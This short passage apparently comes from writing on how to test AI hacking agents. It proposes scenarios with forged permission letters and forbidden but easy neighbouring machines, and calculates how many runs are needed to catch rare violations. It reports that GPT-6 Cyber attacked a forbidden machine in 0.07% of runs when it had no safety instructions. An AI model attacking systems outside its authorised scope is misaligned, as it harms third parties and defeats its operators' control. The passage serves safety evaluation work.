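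For a hacking agent, a realistic test would include forged permission letters, addresses that now belong to someone else, and neighbouring machines that are easy to attack but forbidden. It would also need many runs. If an agent attacks a forbidden machine in 0.07% of runs, as GPT-6 Cyber did without safety instructions, a tester who runs it 300 times has about an 81% chance of seeing no violations. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 4,300 runs.
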